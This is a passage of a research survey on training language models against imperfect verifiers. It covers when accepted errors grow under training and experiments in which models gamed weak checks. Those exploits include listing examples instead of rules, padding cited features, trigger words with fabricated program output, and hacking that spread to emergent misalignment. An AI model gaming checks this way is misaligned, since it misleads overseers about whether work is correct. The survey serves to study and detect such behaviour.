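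Even combining tests and judges leaves some errors. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write Lean specifications for programming problems. Many Lean postconditions can't be run directly, so each specification also includes an executable version. The harness runs this version on correct and incorrect outputs, and language models judge whether the specification matches the problem. Within four attempts per problem, a 27-billion-parameter model could specify 14.3% of test problems before training and 84.3% after.

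The team used similar checks to build a dataset of 3,037 problems, then looked for errors the checks had missed. They tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agreed, which exposed mistakes in 31 problems. In 19 of these, the mistake was in the version that the tests never run. Experts also reviewed the 300 problems in the test set and found errors in 21, and an attempted correctness proof exposed one more. In total, about 7% of the test set had errors, even though these problems had passed both the tests and the judges. In nine cases, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so proving that they agreed could not have revealed it.

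## Why training can favor accepted errors

A verifier that accepts some wrong answers does limited harm unless training makes those answers more common. Moya and colleagues work out mathematically when this happens, assuming the verifier applies the same rule throughout training and accepts every correct answer.

### What the reward adds together

Under these assumptions, every answer belongs to one of three groups. For the golf-cart problem they could be:

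- Correct answers, such as the right formulation, which returns 29.
- Accepted errors, such as a formulation that reads the 60% limit as 64% and also returns 29.
- Rejected answers, such as a formulation that omits the whole-number requirement and returns 28.57.

Let C, E and R be the probabilities that the policy's next answer is correct, an accepted error or rejected. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, then

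expected reward = C + E

Shifting probability from correct answers to accepted errors leaves this sum unchanged.

Write A for the acceptance rate, C + E, and h for the hacked share, E ÷ A. Then C = A(1 − h), and over a short stretch of training

change in C = (1 − h) × (change in A) − A × (change in h)

Training can raise the share of answers a verifier accepts while also raising the hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness falls when the loss from the second change outweighs the gain from the first. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers and a quarter of those are wrong. If acceptance and the hacked share each rise by one percentage point, higher acceptance adds about 0.75 points to correctness and the higher hacked share removes about 0.60, for a net gain of about 0.15 points. If the hacked share rises by two points instead, the loss doubles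 to about 1.20 points and correctness falls by about 0.45 points.

Moya and colleagues model training as *gradient flow*, in which the parameters move continuously in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Expected reward therefore keeps rising until the gradient is zero, at which point the policy stops changing too. So whenever correctness is falling, expected reward must be rising.

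This kind of training therefore produces a rising reward curve whether the answers are getting better or worse, so the curve is not evidence of progress on the task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of weak test suites, describes training reward as a record of the reward given rather than of what the model learned.

### One prompt and three answers

In the simplest case, there is one prompt with three possible answers, one from each group. The policy has an adjustable score for each answer, and an answer's probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all three. Gradient flow changes the scores at these rates:

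- Correct answer: C × R
- Accepted error: E × R
- Rejected answer: −(C + E) × R

With C = 0.2, E = 0.1 and R = 0.7, the rates are +0.14, +0.07 and −0.21. The logarithm of E ÷ C, which is the log-odds that an accepted answer is wrong, equals the error's score minus the correct answer's score. It therefore changes at 0.07 − 0.14 = −0.07, and the hacked share shrinks. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the rate is +0.07 and the hacked share grows. In general,

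rate of change of the log-odds = R × (E − C)

so the hacked share grows exactly when it is above one half.

The two accepted answers earn the same reward, but the policy produces the likelier one more often, so training reinforces it more. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same feedback loop for any number of answers in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied why trained policies lose variety rather than why they make mistakes, and concluded that one answer eventually takes over even when several earn the same reward.

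The table adds a case in which the error is already common.

| Correct, error, rejected | Log-odds of the error | Correctness | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | −0.07 | +0.050 | +0.069 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | +0.07 | +0.018 | +0.069 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | +0.15 | −0.002 | +0.077 |

(The last three columns are rates of change at that moment.)

Reward rises at the same rate in the first two cases, although the hacked share is shrinking in one and growing in the other. When the policy starts at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, correctness improves at first because both accepted answers gain probability from the rejected one. But the error keeps growing relative to the correct answer and eventually takes nearly all the probability, so correctness later falls. Someone who checked correctness only early in the run would see a real improvement and could miss the decline.

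### The growth equation

In a language model, answers don't have separate scores. They depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. To handle this, Moya and colleagues give each group a vector: the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability. It points in the direction of the parameter change that raises that probability fastest. With v_C, v_E and v_R for the three groups, the log-odds change at the rate

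A(1 − A) × [(v_E − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + h × |v_E − v_C|²]

The hacked share grows when the sum in the square brackets is positive. Its two terms have different causes:

- *Correctness-to-hack leakage* is the product of the two differences. It is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. It is negative if that change favors correct answers over accepted errors.
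- *Hack bias* is the term with h. Accepted errors make up a fraction h of the answers that training reinforces, so they pull the policy toward more of the same. This term is never negative, and it grows with the hacked share if the vectors stay the same.

The factor A(1 − A) affects only the speed. It is small when the verifier accepts almost everything or almost nothing.

In the three-answer case, leakage is −1 and |v_E − v_C|² is 2, so the sum is 2h − 1, which is positive when h is above one half, as before. With other vectors, the threshold for h can be much lower or higher.

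### How a small share of errors can grow

Moya and colleagues show this with a small model whose answers share four parameters. One feature separates correct answers from accepted errors, and the threshold depends on the rejected answers' values for that feature.

Suppose this feature is program length and that, for some larger planning problem, correct programs have 40 lines and accepted errors have 20 because they leave out constraints. Rejected programs average 35 lines, since long programs crash more often. If 30% of accepted programs are errors, accepted programs average 34 lines, slightly fewer than rejected ones. Training therefore pushes the policy toward shorter programs, which are more often errors. The share of accepted programs that are errors grows from 30%, even though correct programs start out more than twice as common as accepted errors.

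If only 10% of accepted programs are errors, accepted programs average 38 lines. Training then favors longer programs, and the share of hacked programs shrinks. The threshold is 25%, where the two averages are equal. The table converts the four settings that Moya and colleagues used into program lengths.

| Average length of rejected programs | The hacked share grows if it is above |
| --- | --- |
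| 25 lines | 75% |
| 30 lines | 50% |
| 35 lines | 25% |
| 45 lines | 0% |

In the last row, rejected programs are longer than even the correct ones. Leakage is then positive, and any accepted errors are enough to make the hacked share grow. In the first row, the shared feature protects the policy because most rejected programs resemble the accepted errors.

These thresholds apply at the start of training and can move as the policy changes. In the simulation that corresponds to 35 lines, a policy that started with a 30% hacked share first gained correctness and then lost it.

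A real model has many relevant features, and nobody has measured these vectors for a policy trained with a solver. Measuring them would require knowing which accepted answers are wrong, which the verifier doesn't show.

### What the verifier's record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a trainer can't, in general, find the accepted errors by studying the training run more closely. They assume the trainer has a record of every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter value and gradient, but no information about correctness other than the verdicts.

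The proof compares two training runs that start from the same model and use the same random choices. The only difference is which accepted answers are really correct. Both runs begin by sampling the same answer. The verifier gives it the same verdict, so the policy makes the same update and then samples the same next answer. Repeating this argument shows that the two records stay identical however long training lasts. Three limits follow:

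- **Detection.** Suppose one run has no accepted errors and the other has some. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both or in neither, so its chance of detecting errors equals its chance of a false alarm.
- **Identification.** Suppose both runs have accepted errors, but the correct answers in one are the errors in the other. Any guess about a particular accepted answer is right in one run and wrong in the other. Even a monitor that knows errors exist can't guarantee better than a 50% chance of labeling that answer correctly.
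- **Control.** A trainer could adjust the updates to reduce accepted errors while keeping the correct answers. But an adjustment that does this in one run reduces the correct answers in the other, so no method based only on the record can guarantee success in both.

For the golf carts, a million more comparisons with 29 would not separate the 60% formulation from the 64% one.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment of correct and wrong answers, but some monitors may still work in practice. A person who reads the problem knows that the limit is 60%, and solving again with 82 guests also exposes the mistake. Both methods add information that the original verdicts lacked. Moya and colleagues add it by auditing some accepted answers, labeling them correct or wrong, and using those labels to correct the updates.

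### Errors that repeat and errors at random

An earlier paper, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models a verifier that makes mistakes at random, accepting any wrong answer with one fixed probability and any correct answer with another. If the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, wrong answers receive less reward on average and training eventually eliminates them, though the mistakes slow learning.

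The case with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 shows why this conclusion doesn't carry over. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 22% of wrong ones (0.2 ÷ 0.9). If it made these errors at random, training would eliminate the wrong answers. But it accepts the same wrong answer every time, so that answer gets the same reward as the correct one and becomes the model's dominant answer.

Comparing a solver's result with a stored number produces errors of this repeatable kind. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call errors *systematic* when they depend on what the answer contains. They argue that a verifier's overall error rate can't predict the effect of such errors, because the effect depends on how common the pattern that triggers them is at the start of training and how compatible it is with correct work. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* uses the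 random-error theory to predict that weak but informative test suites won't amplify wrong programs. But weak tests also produce repeatable errors, so only an experiment can settle whether that prediction holds.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Unlike gradient flow, practical training takes finite steps, estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, and often adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model. For a single prompt with a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of the update but not its direction, so the threshold of one half in the three-answer case should remain. Across many prompts, the division changes how much each prompt counts. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) name the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative updates as the field's largest gap. The growth equation fills only part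 of that gap because it describes plain gradient flow.

A drift penalty can stop the hacked share from growing, at least in the ideal case. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, the best policy under such a penalty has the form

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted answer gets the same factor, so accepted answers keep their starting proportions. With β = 0.2 and starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is about 0.33, 0.66 and 0.02. Correctness has tripled, but two thirds of accepted answers are still wrong.

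This result assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the policy can adjust each answer separately. Moya and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the probability of accepted errors can change under a penalty, but the limit is useless when the penalty is weak. If the verifier accepts 30% of answers at the start and the penalty weight β is 0.005, the limit is above 100 percentage points, which is more than any probability can change.

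If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer. Suppose 20% of the policy's answers are correct and accepted, and another 10% are correct but rejected because they report revenue in thousands of dollars. If training raises the accepted group to 25% and eliminates the rejected one, total correctness falls from 30% to 25%. The growth equation still describes the mix of accepted answers in this case, but not total correctness.

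The verifier may also change during training. If a trainer adds a test that catches the accepted error in the 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 case, the reward drops from 0.3 to 0.1 even though the policy is the same. A sudden fall in reward can therefore result from an improvement in the verifier.

Even a verifier with a fixed rule can become less accurate as the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a model judging without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. An error rate measured before training may therefore be much too low by the end.

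## Experiments that trained models against faulty verifiers

The growth equation of Moya and colleagues shows that training can make wrong answers that the verifier accepts more common, but not how often this happens. To find out, several groups have trained models against a verifier with a known flaw and scored the answers with a better check not used in training. In some experiments the policy stopped doing the task, and in others the flaw made almost no difference.

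### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a short logic program expressing a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier runs the program on the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it picks out every eastbound train and no westbound one.

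The instructions require a rule, but this verifier also accepts a program that just lists the eastbound trains by name.

Helff and colleagues detect such shortcuts by renaming the trains and cars and running the same answer again. If train0 becomes t1, a rule about red cars still works, but a list that names train0 no longer matches anything. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

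The table shows results for 1,000 puzzles. The hacked share is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Hacked share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 80% | 84 | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 368 | 43.9% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 45% | 0 | 0% |
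| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 39% | 13 | 3.3% |

(The paper gives 84 shortcuts for GPT-5 mini at high effort, but its counts by difficulty add up to 83.)

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more genuine rules but also took more shortcuts, mainly on puzzles beyond its ability. On the 250 hardest puzzles, at high effort, it found about 110 genuine rules and took 59 shortcuts, so about 35% of its accepted answers were wrong.

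Some shortcuts looked like rules. On one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote a formula with the right structure, but its conditions named individual cars instead of properties such as color. Helff and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded concealment. GPT-5 may instead have used that structure only to meet the required format, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Models without RLVR training, such as GPT-4o and Mistral's Ministral 3, took no shortcuts. This suggests that RLVR may encourage shortcuts, but the models differ in many other ways, and Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts, since the released Olmo 3 models were trained with it and took none. GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the overall rise on harder puzzles depends heavily on that one model.

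Their training experiment is better evidence. They took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from the stage before its RLVR training and trained two copies on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward for passing with the original names, and the other for passing with new ones. The maximum reward was 10.

With the weaker verifier, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the trained reward kept rising but the score with new names leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the stronger verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Only the verifier differed, so the weak check is the likely cause, although one run of each kind isn't enough to estimate how much the size and timing of the gap would vary.

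### Weak and strong unit tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang studied a shortage of unit tests, a flaw that was not planted deliberately. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per exercise, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises for 400 steps of GRPO, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Everything else was the same. Zhang repeated the procedure with two other models, which had 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, and preregistered the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them.

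The weak original tests inflated the reward but did no measurable harm. Policies trained on them earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the others, but scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 new exercises graded with the extra tests, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 higher. Incorrect programs that passed the tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which does not show a clear trend.

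Neither group of policies learned much, which makes this result less reassuring. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second set. The interval includes a loss of 0.74 points, which would be roughly a third of the average gain.

The extra tests also contain mistakes. Using written rules that a person had approved, Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6% were really wrong. The others had failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. The true hacked share was therefore probably closer to 7% than to 15%.

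Before training, Zhang also tried to predict which exercises would produce accepted errors. For this audit, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and measured what fraction of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Exercises that ranked high on this measure also tended to rank high during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings). On the 77 exercises flagged in the audit, 45.9% of rewarded programs were accepted errors, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for just 18 exercises would have removed about half of the accepted errors.

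The audit requires the stronger tests, and a trainer who has them could use them as the reward. The audit is more useful when those tests are too slow or too expensive to run on every rollout but practical to run on a few samples per problem.

Zhang also checked whether the policies had learned new ways to pass. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of accepted errors before training as after. The largest source of errors produced 55 wrong programs, all different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models already made and did not teach them to exploit the tests.

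New 800-step runs with the two smaller models also showed no growth. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this is weak evidence because the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a four-percentage-point rise.

### A task with an exact true reward

Arunkumar and colleagues avoided relying on an imperfect reference by choosing a task in which a program can compute the true quality of every answer. In this task, an access policy allows or blocks a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool, based on ten features, including the user's role and the target. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all and work out exactly which features determine each decision. The model being trained has to explain a decision by citing those features.

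Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three has a recall, precision and F1 score of 1. If it also cites five irrelevant features, recall stays at 1, but precision falls to 3/8 and the F1 score to 0.55. The exact reward is the F1 score minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

The researchers then built seven faulty verifiers. One, the *sufficiency* verifier, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. It gives both explanations the maximum score, because a sufficient set of features remains sufficient when more are added.

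The experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps, with the exact reward scoring every rollout in the background. The model started with a true score of 0.731. Under the sufficiency verifier, it learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training. On 96 new cases, the final model scored 0.940 under the verifier, but its true score had fallen to 0.667. A second run ended with a true score of 0.639, while two models trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

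Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues audited each verifier without using the policy model. They generated explanations of known quality for 60 requests and measured how often the verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. They call this rate the *selection error*.

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
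| Sufficiency | Ignores padding | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores padding | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| 15% noise | Misreads each feature with a probability of 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Can't distinguish some similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one of the policy's rules | About 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |

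(Where there are two scores, they come from two runs.)

The seventh verifier was a language model that judged which features an explanation cited. Its scores were too generous at first, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. But its selection error in the audit was only 0.090, and the trained policy reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. A verifier can give wrong scores without doing much harm if it ranks answers correctly, because a group-relative advantage depends on comparisons between answers. This result comes from only one run, so it is weak evidence for trusting judges in general.

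The outcome-only verifier had the worst selection error but was not the most damaging. Almost every explanation included the right decision, so almost every rollout earned full reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no training signal, and the policy's true score hardly changed. But a saturated reward doesn't guarantee that the policy won't change. In a later repetition, one outcome-only run ended 0.094 below its exact-reward control while the verifier still gave near-perfect scores.

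The researchers combined these observations in a formula:

damage ≈ k × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

Damage is the difference in true score between a policy trained with the faulty verifier and one trained on the exact reward. The constant k was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated explanations and 0.77 for those that underrated them, probably because a policy can learn to produce explanations that are overrated, while a verifier that is too harsh mostly removes some of the learning signal.

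The formula fitted the original 13 runs well, but the researchers derived it after seeing the results. When they repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, the constants fell to about 0.57 and 0.18. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten repetitions, clearly in seven. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 originally. On this evidence, the audit can identify the more dangerous verifiers but can't predict how much performance a run will lose.

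### Errors at random

Noise of 15% was harmful in the access-policy task partly because each explanation involves ten features, so the chance of misreading at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a much coarser kind of noise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and, with probability p, reversed every test result for every rollout in a group. They redrew the noise each time a prompt came up.

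Without noise, the model averaged 0.890 late in training. The average stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20%, was 2.0 points lower at 30%, and was substantially lower at 40%.

The way group-relative advantages are calculated explains why so much noise had so little effect. If three of eight rollouts are correct and the reward is binary, correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.29 and wrong ones −0.77. Reversing the rewards for the whole group reverses these signs. If this happens with probability p = 0.2, the average advantage of a correct rollout is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 1.29 ≈ +0.77, and that of a wrong one is about −0.46. In general, noise multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2p, so training still pushes the policy in the right direction when p is below 0.5, but less strongly as p rises, and the average advantage is zero at p = 0.5.

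Noise that affects rollouts separately can change their order within a group, and it seems to do more harm than noise that affects whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 when the noise reversed whole groups, 0.863 when it reversed single rollouts, and 0.852 when it reversed single test results. The last two scores are each averages of only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues caution that, given the uncertainty in their results, 20% noise could cause a loss of up to 2.9 points. They also note that the results don't establish a general threshold and that they did not model persistent blind spots. Other papers cite the work less cautiously, as evidence that training tolerates 15% noise.

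The researchers also tried two language models as verifiers, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller judge accepted were wrong. The decline looks like reward hacking, although this was a single run and they didn't identify an exploit.

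### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues planted repeatable errors in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for up to 500 steps. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

| Verifier's error | What the policy did | Effect on true accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
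| Makes mistakes at random | Had nothing to exploit | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Stopped using the format | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Qwen switched to Chinese; Olmo added repetitive words that fooled the language detector | Rose after a longer delay |
| Accepts answers that are close enough | Gave approximate answers | Stalled below the normal level |
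| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Added the word and mostly reasoned as before | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Wrote Python-like code and made up its output | Collapsed to nearly zero |

When the verifier wrongly rejects some correct answers, the policy can still earn reward by giving correct answers in another form, but a verifier that accepts wrong answers lets the policy earn reward without being correct. With the "close enough" rule, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and training stalled because nearly every rollout earned the same reward.

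The two trigger words had different effects because of the behavior that came with each. The policy could put "Certainly" in front of ordinary reasoning, but to use "python" it imitated running a program, which it could not do. On the sum above, it reported −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained models with many three-token phrases as triggers. For each phrase, they first calculated the average true advantage of the untrained model's answers that contained it. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to appear in bad answers, and to a stall if they tended to appear in good ones. Rare phrases from bad answers usually became even rarer, since answers containing them seldom earned reward for being correct.

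A verifier with a lower overall error rate did not always produce a better model. In one experiment, the verifier accepted approximate answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers than a rule that allowed errors in both directions, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially Olmo. They had probably learned to overestimate or underestimate.

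Using a correct verifier at one step in ten largely prevented the stalls, but preventing a collapse required using it at one step in two. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger anyway. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty verifier accepted them all and provided no learning signal, so all the learning came from the steps with the correct verifier.

### Why the results differ

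The experiments vary in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Policy's parameters | Steps | Verifier's flaw | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helff and colleagues | 7 billion | 500 | Accepts lists of examples | Shortcuts spread after step 250 |
| Zhang | 1–1.5 billion | 400–800 | Has too few unit tests | No detected growth in errors |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | About 4 billion | Mostly 150 | Ignores padding | Padding spread and quality fell |
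| Plesner and colleagues | 8 billion | About 260 | Reverses results at random | Little loss up to 30% noise |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion | 500 | Accepts wrong answers with a trigger | Accuracy stalled or collapsed |

**Model size** alone explains little about which models exploit faulty verifiers. Zhang's experiment used the smallest models, but the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was barely larger and quickly exploited planted errors. In the train puzzles, GPT-5 nano took far more shortcuts than GPT-5. Nobody has repeated the unit-test experiment with much larger models, so its result may not hold for them.

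A model's size may matter more for how easily its errors can be detected. Zhang asked the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones that the verifier had accepted. DeepSeek ranked the correct program higher in about 89% of pairs when the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had written the incorrect ones, but in only 62% when DeepSeek had written the programs itself. The exercises differed, so the comparison is rough.

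Longer training can increase exploitation by giving a policy more time to find an exploit, provided the verifier contains one that raises reward. In the train-puzzle experiment, almost no gap had appeared by step 250. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 differ only in about three more weeks of RLVR, yet Olmo 3.1, which had the extra training, took 13 shortcuts and Olmo 3 took none. But padding rose sharply within roughly the first 50 steps, while 800 steps on weak unit tests produced no detectable growth in exploitation.

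The kind of error accounts for more of the difference. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and every exploit that spread relied on repeatable errors. But the weak unit tests also made repeatable errors, and exploits of those errors didn't spread.

A plausible reason is that the successful exploits each worked on many prompts. A policy can list examples in every train puzzle, pad every explanation and write "python" in every sum. Rewarding one of these behaviors on one prompt makes it more likely on the others. The wrong MBPP programs were mostly specific to one exercise, so reinforcing one would do little to help the policy pass the others.

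There may also have been little room for growth. On the exercises where the audit had found only accepted errors, 94.6% of rewarded programs in groups with mixed rewards were wrong. On most other exercises, accepted errors were rare to begin with.

**Access to the exploit** is also necessary, because training can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. Greater ability can give a model that access. When Arunkumar and colleagues used the sufficiency verifier to train a Phi model that started at 0.672, it lost only 0.017 relative to its control. After more preliminary training, the same model started at 0.764 and lost 0.087. But access isn't enough, because the untrained models in Zhang's experiment already wrote wrong programs that passed the weak tests, and these programs did not become more common with training.

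The explanation that best fits the results is that an exploit spreads when the policy can already produce it occasionally and it earns reward on many prompts. None of these experiments tests this directly. A direct test could train models on the same exercises with two weak sets of tests that initially accept the same share of wrong programs. The gaps in one set would differ for every exercise, while all the tests in the other would omit the same kind of input, such as empty lists. If the explanation is right, the number of wrong programs accepted should grow much more with the shared gap.

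### Does learned exploitation spread to other behavior?

A model that learns an exploit in training may also use it on new tasks. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access policies of a kind it had not seen in training. It still cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Citing almost everything happened to score well on these policies, so the model's F1 score of 0.779 was the highest of any they tested. Choosing a model by F1 score alone would therefore have selected the one that padded its citations.

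A model trained against faulty verifiers may also find new exploits more readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* introduces a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used held-out exploits significantly more often, whether or not the researchers had asked them to hack. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) built *Countdown-Code*, another testbed for studying how hacking generalizes. Zhang describes its hacking as coming from contaminated examples copied from another model, which means a policy can start reinforcement learning already knowing an exploit.

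Learning to cheat on tests may make a model behave badly elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack coding tasks later showed misaligned behavior in unrelated evaluations. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute partly reproduced this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two setups from the original work, one based on prompts and the other on synthetic training documents. The prompts led to more extreme examples of misalignment, but some runs with synthetic documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was among the most misaligned, so the effect doesn't require a very large model.

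These findings may not apply to every error that a verifier accepts. Failing to handle an unusual input may be an honest mistake, whereas tampering with the tests is cheating that the model could recognize. Zhang points out that the wrong MBPP programs lack this element of cheating, which may be what links hacking to wider misalignment. However, the unit-test experiment did not measure misalignment.

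A model could also come to care about the grader itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it. The boat that circled in CoastRunners was hacking its reward but had no concept of a grader. A model that decided not to tamper with its tests only because it expected a grader to notice would be reward-seeking, even though it behaved as intended.

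Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI developed a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained copies of a model from different points in its RLVR training on synthetic documents about what its grader rewards. In one example, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and another authority that prefers ordinary for-loops. The model then has to choose between the two styles. OpenAI explains that the researchers included an opposing authority because documents about the grader alone could make list comprehensions more common just by mentioning them. The opposing authorities were the user, OpenAI's leadership and, as a less prominent control, a fictional EU regulation.

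*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after RLVR. This was one attempt on one family of models, made during a training course, so it doesn't refute the original study. But it suggests that RLVR doesn't always make a model seek reward.

The result also fits the experiments in which Olmo models learned exploits, since a model can hack a verifier without reasoning about what the grader rewards. A more direct test would apply the contrastive method to the two Olmo models that Helff and colleagues trained on puzzles about trains, only one of which learned to exploit its verifier. If that model sided with the grader more often than the other, this would suggest that learning the exploit had made it more reward-seeking.

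## Testing the verifier and auditing the run

Researchers could have found many of the exploits in these experiments before training by submitting wrong answers to the verifier and checking whether they passed. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, did this systematically with *fuzzing*, a software-testing technique that generates large numbers of awkward inputs.

### Submitting wrong answers before training

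Ray wrote three verifiers with deliberate but realistic bugs, and a stricter version of each. The verifiers checked arithmetic answers, short Python functions, and tool calls, which are structured requests that an AI agent sends to other software, such as a calendar. A script then altered answers in known ways and submitted each altered answer to both versions.

| Verifier | Examples of its bugs | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted by the strict version |
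| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Takes the first number in the text, allows nearby values | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | Checks that the required fields exist, but not their values | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | Runs only the visible tests, accepts printed text as a result | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates don't measure how often verifiers fail in practice, because Ray planted the bugs and chose answers likely to trigger them. The zeros apply only to the generated answers.

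The buggy arithmetic verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Adding the fixes one at a time showed which ones mattered. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the number accepted to 28. A check for contradictory final answers caught none of those 28, but a tighter numerical tolerance caught them all.

Ray also tested existing tools. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Whether these count as wrong depends on the format the task requires. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore include how many answers the verifier could parse and how many correct ones it accepted.

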